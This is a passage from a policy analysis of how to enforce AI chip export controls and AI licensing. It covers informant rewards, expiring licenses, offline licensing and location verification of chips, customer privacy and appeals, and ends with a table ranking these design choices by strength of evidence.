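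Employees often know about a violation long before officials do. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in May 2026 and sent to the House, would pay them to report it. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, an informant whose original information led to a successful case would receive 10% to 30% of the fines collected. BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of receiving a credible report and update the informant every 30 days. Employers could not dismiss or harass people for reporting lawfully.

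The reward on a fine the size of Applied Materials' would be between $25 million and $76 million, but the informant gets a share only of what the government collects. An employee of a foreign shell company that has few assets US officials can seize might receive nothing and would have little protection from retaliation. The bill should therefore work best against large firms that can pay, so it would fit well with a license that covers only those firms.

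The sponsors modeled the bill on the Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower program for financial fraud, according to Dakota War College's *Rounds Introduces Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American AI Chips into China*. Evidence from corporate fraud suggests that financial rewards lead more employees to report. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Dyck, Morse and Zingales, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees revealed 41% of the cases in health care, where a law lets informants share in the money the government recovers, and 14% in other industries. Health care differs in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. The study also covers only the frauds that came to light.

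Paying informants slowly can undo much of the benefit of rewarding them. Informants in the US tax authority's program wait 11 years on average to be paid, which discourages reporting, according to Mondaq's *IRS Whistleblower Program Reform*. At an interest rate of 5%, $10 million paid in 11 years is worth about $5.8 million today.

A separate bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect employees and contractors of AI companies who report security weaknesses, legal violations or serious dangers. It was still pending in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill would cover reports of dangerous conduct that breaks no export rule, such as a developer ignoring signs that a model is unsafe.

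### Licenses that expire

A license that expires requires the company to show regularly that it still qualifies, while a permanent one stays in force until officials find a reason to withdraw it. BIS export licenses normally last four years, and New York's registrations last two. Four years is a long time for a frontier developer, whose models may change completely within a year.

Short licenses are a problem when reviews are slow. At an average review time of 62 days, a company with a 90-day license would spend most of each license term waiting for the next one. US administrative law usually avoids this by keeping the old license in force while the agency considers a timely renewal application. The export control statute exempts BIS from that provision, so an AI law would have to include its own version.

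#### Chips that stop working

Hardware could make a license expire. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), James Petrie described *offline licensing*, in which the authority would issue a digitally signed license allowing a particular chip a set amount of use. The chip would verify the signature, count down as it worked, and stop when the allowance ran out, until it received a new license. It would not need a permanent internet connection.

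Such a system would sharply reduce the value of smuggled chips. In the earlier example of 100,000 smuggled chips a year, buyers eventually had 500,000 working chips. If each chip stopped within 90 days of leaving lawful hands, at most about 25,000 would be working at any time.

Petrie thought some existing chips could support a basic version within a year through a firmware update. Nvidia's H100 appeared to have the necessary security features. Someone with physical access to a chip could still defeat the system, though he expected this to be expensive and hard to repeat across thousands of chips.

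Nvidia opposes offline licensing. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that any built-in "kill switch" would give hackers a target and damage trust in American technology. The objection is serious because a stolen signing key or a faulty update could stop many lawfully used computers at once. No government has tried offline licensing on a large scale, so its reliability is unknown.

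#### Chips that report their location

Location checks are much closer to use. One method relies on the speed of light. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if a trusted server in Singapore sends a chip a message and gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometers of the server. Guangzhou, in southern China, is about 2,600 kilometers away, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow reply is only weak evidence that a chip is far away, because a busy network can also cause delays.

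Nvidia's version, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. A program on the customer's servers sends data about the chips to Nvidia's cloud service. It works with three generations of chips, but only the two newest, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, can also prove cryptographically that the hardware is genuine, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The H100 and H200 belong to the third, older generation.

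On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that specialized AI clouds outside the United States would have to install the program. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that it already covered more than 100,000 chips. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world had computing power equal to about 22 million H100s at the end of 2025. Even if all 100,000 chips were powerful B300s, they would make up less than 2% of that total. Nvidia gave no installation deadline and no penalty for refusing, although it could withhold new chips from clouds that refuse.

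The US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), as introduced, would give the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on covered chips. A House committee approved an amended version 42–0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). By November the bill was part of the Senate's version of the annual defense bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

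Like the AI Overwatch Act, the bill is due to go into the final defense package but is not yet law. Eastland reports that the current version would require location tracking or another way of monitoring inventory. An industry group that includes Nvidia earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia's decision to require its own system abroad weakens that objection.

Location checks would have helped investigators looking for Megaspeed's missing chips. They do not show who is using a chip, so they help enforce controls on smuggling much more than controls on remote access.

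### Customer privacy

An authority can ask a provider for three increasingly sensitive kinds of information: who the customer is, how much computing power the customer uses, and what they use it for. The first two are usually enough to identify a very large training run, but a host looking for misuse of a model may need the third.

In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), Előd Takáts showed that when a law penalizes banks for failing to report suspicious customers but not for filing useless reports, higher fines can lead them to report almost anything. Investigators then have too many reports to find the important ones. US financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2023. A small fee for each report, or a clear threshold below which nobody has to report, would reduce the number of reports and protect more customers' privacy.

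American courts have also limited how officials collect customer records. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city law that made hotels show their guest registers to police on demand. The Court held that a hotel must be able to seek review from a neutral decision-maker before being punished for refusing. A licensing law could use the same approach by requiring routine reports only on the largest customers and a court order before officials read the content of anyone's work.

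Location programs can also expose commercial information. If Nvidia receives data about how a cloud company's chips are running, it learns about a customer that may also buy from its competitors. A government could have an independent body hold the data and let officials see it only during an audit.

### Published criteria and appeals

A company cannot follow criteria it has not seen, and secret criteria also weaken deterrence, as the June 2026 letter to Anthropic showed. An authority should therefore publish the standard that companies must meet, but keep its inspection plans secret. If it announced which data centers it would visit and when, dishonest operators would prepare. Keeping the plans secret also preserves the discretion that worked well in Gujarat.

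Appeals under US export law are narrow. The Federal Register's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) lets an affected affiliate request a change to a blacklist entry, but the agencies that make the list also decide the request. An AI licensing law could instead send appeals to a separate tribunal with a short deadline. In an emergency, a suspension could take effect at once but end automatically unless the authority defended it at a hearing within, say, 14 days.

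Some evidence suggests that fair treatment improves compliance. *Trust and Compliance* (Braithwaite and Makkai, 1994) studied inspections of Australian nursing homes and found that homes improved more when managers felt inspectors had treated them as trustworthy. The inspectors may have trusted managers who were already likely to improve, so the study does not prove that trust caused the improvement. The stronger argument for appeals is that officials make mistakes, and wrongly suspending a large cloud company would hurt thousands of customers.

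### The choices ranked by strength of evidence

None of this evidence comes from AI licensing. The ranking reflects how convincingly each study or case identifies the effect of a design choice, not how much the choice might help.

| Rank | Design choice | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Auditors that the company neither chooses nor pays | Randomized experiment in Gujarat that measured both honesty and pollution | Tested four changes together |
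| 2 | Information from independent parties | Random audits of Danish taxpayers | Did not randomly assign who reported the income |
| 3 | Well-targeted inspections instead of simply more of them | Randomized experiment in Gujarat | The estimate for targeting depends on a model |
| 4 | A ladder of sanctions | Model of US air pollution enforcement | No experiment |
| 5 | Rewards for informants | Comparison of fraud cases across industries | Health care differs in other ways |
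| 6 | Liability that does not reward ignorance | Economic theory and individual BIS cases | No measured comparison of the standards |
| 7 | Published criteria and appeals | Study of Australian nursing homes | Cannot separate cause from effect |
| 8 | Ownership tests | Experience with financial sanctions | The BIS rule was in force for only six weeks |
| 9 | Limits on the customer data that providers report | Theory of bank reporting, and court decisions | Little evidence on how the limits affect enforcement |
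| 10 | Expiring licenses and location checks | Technical designs and Nvidia's early use | No data on whether they reduce smuggling |
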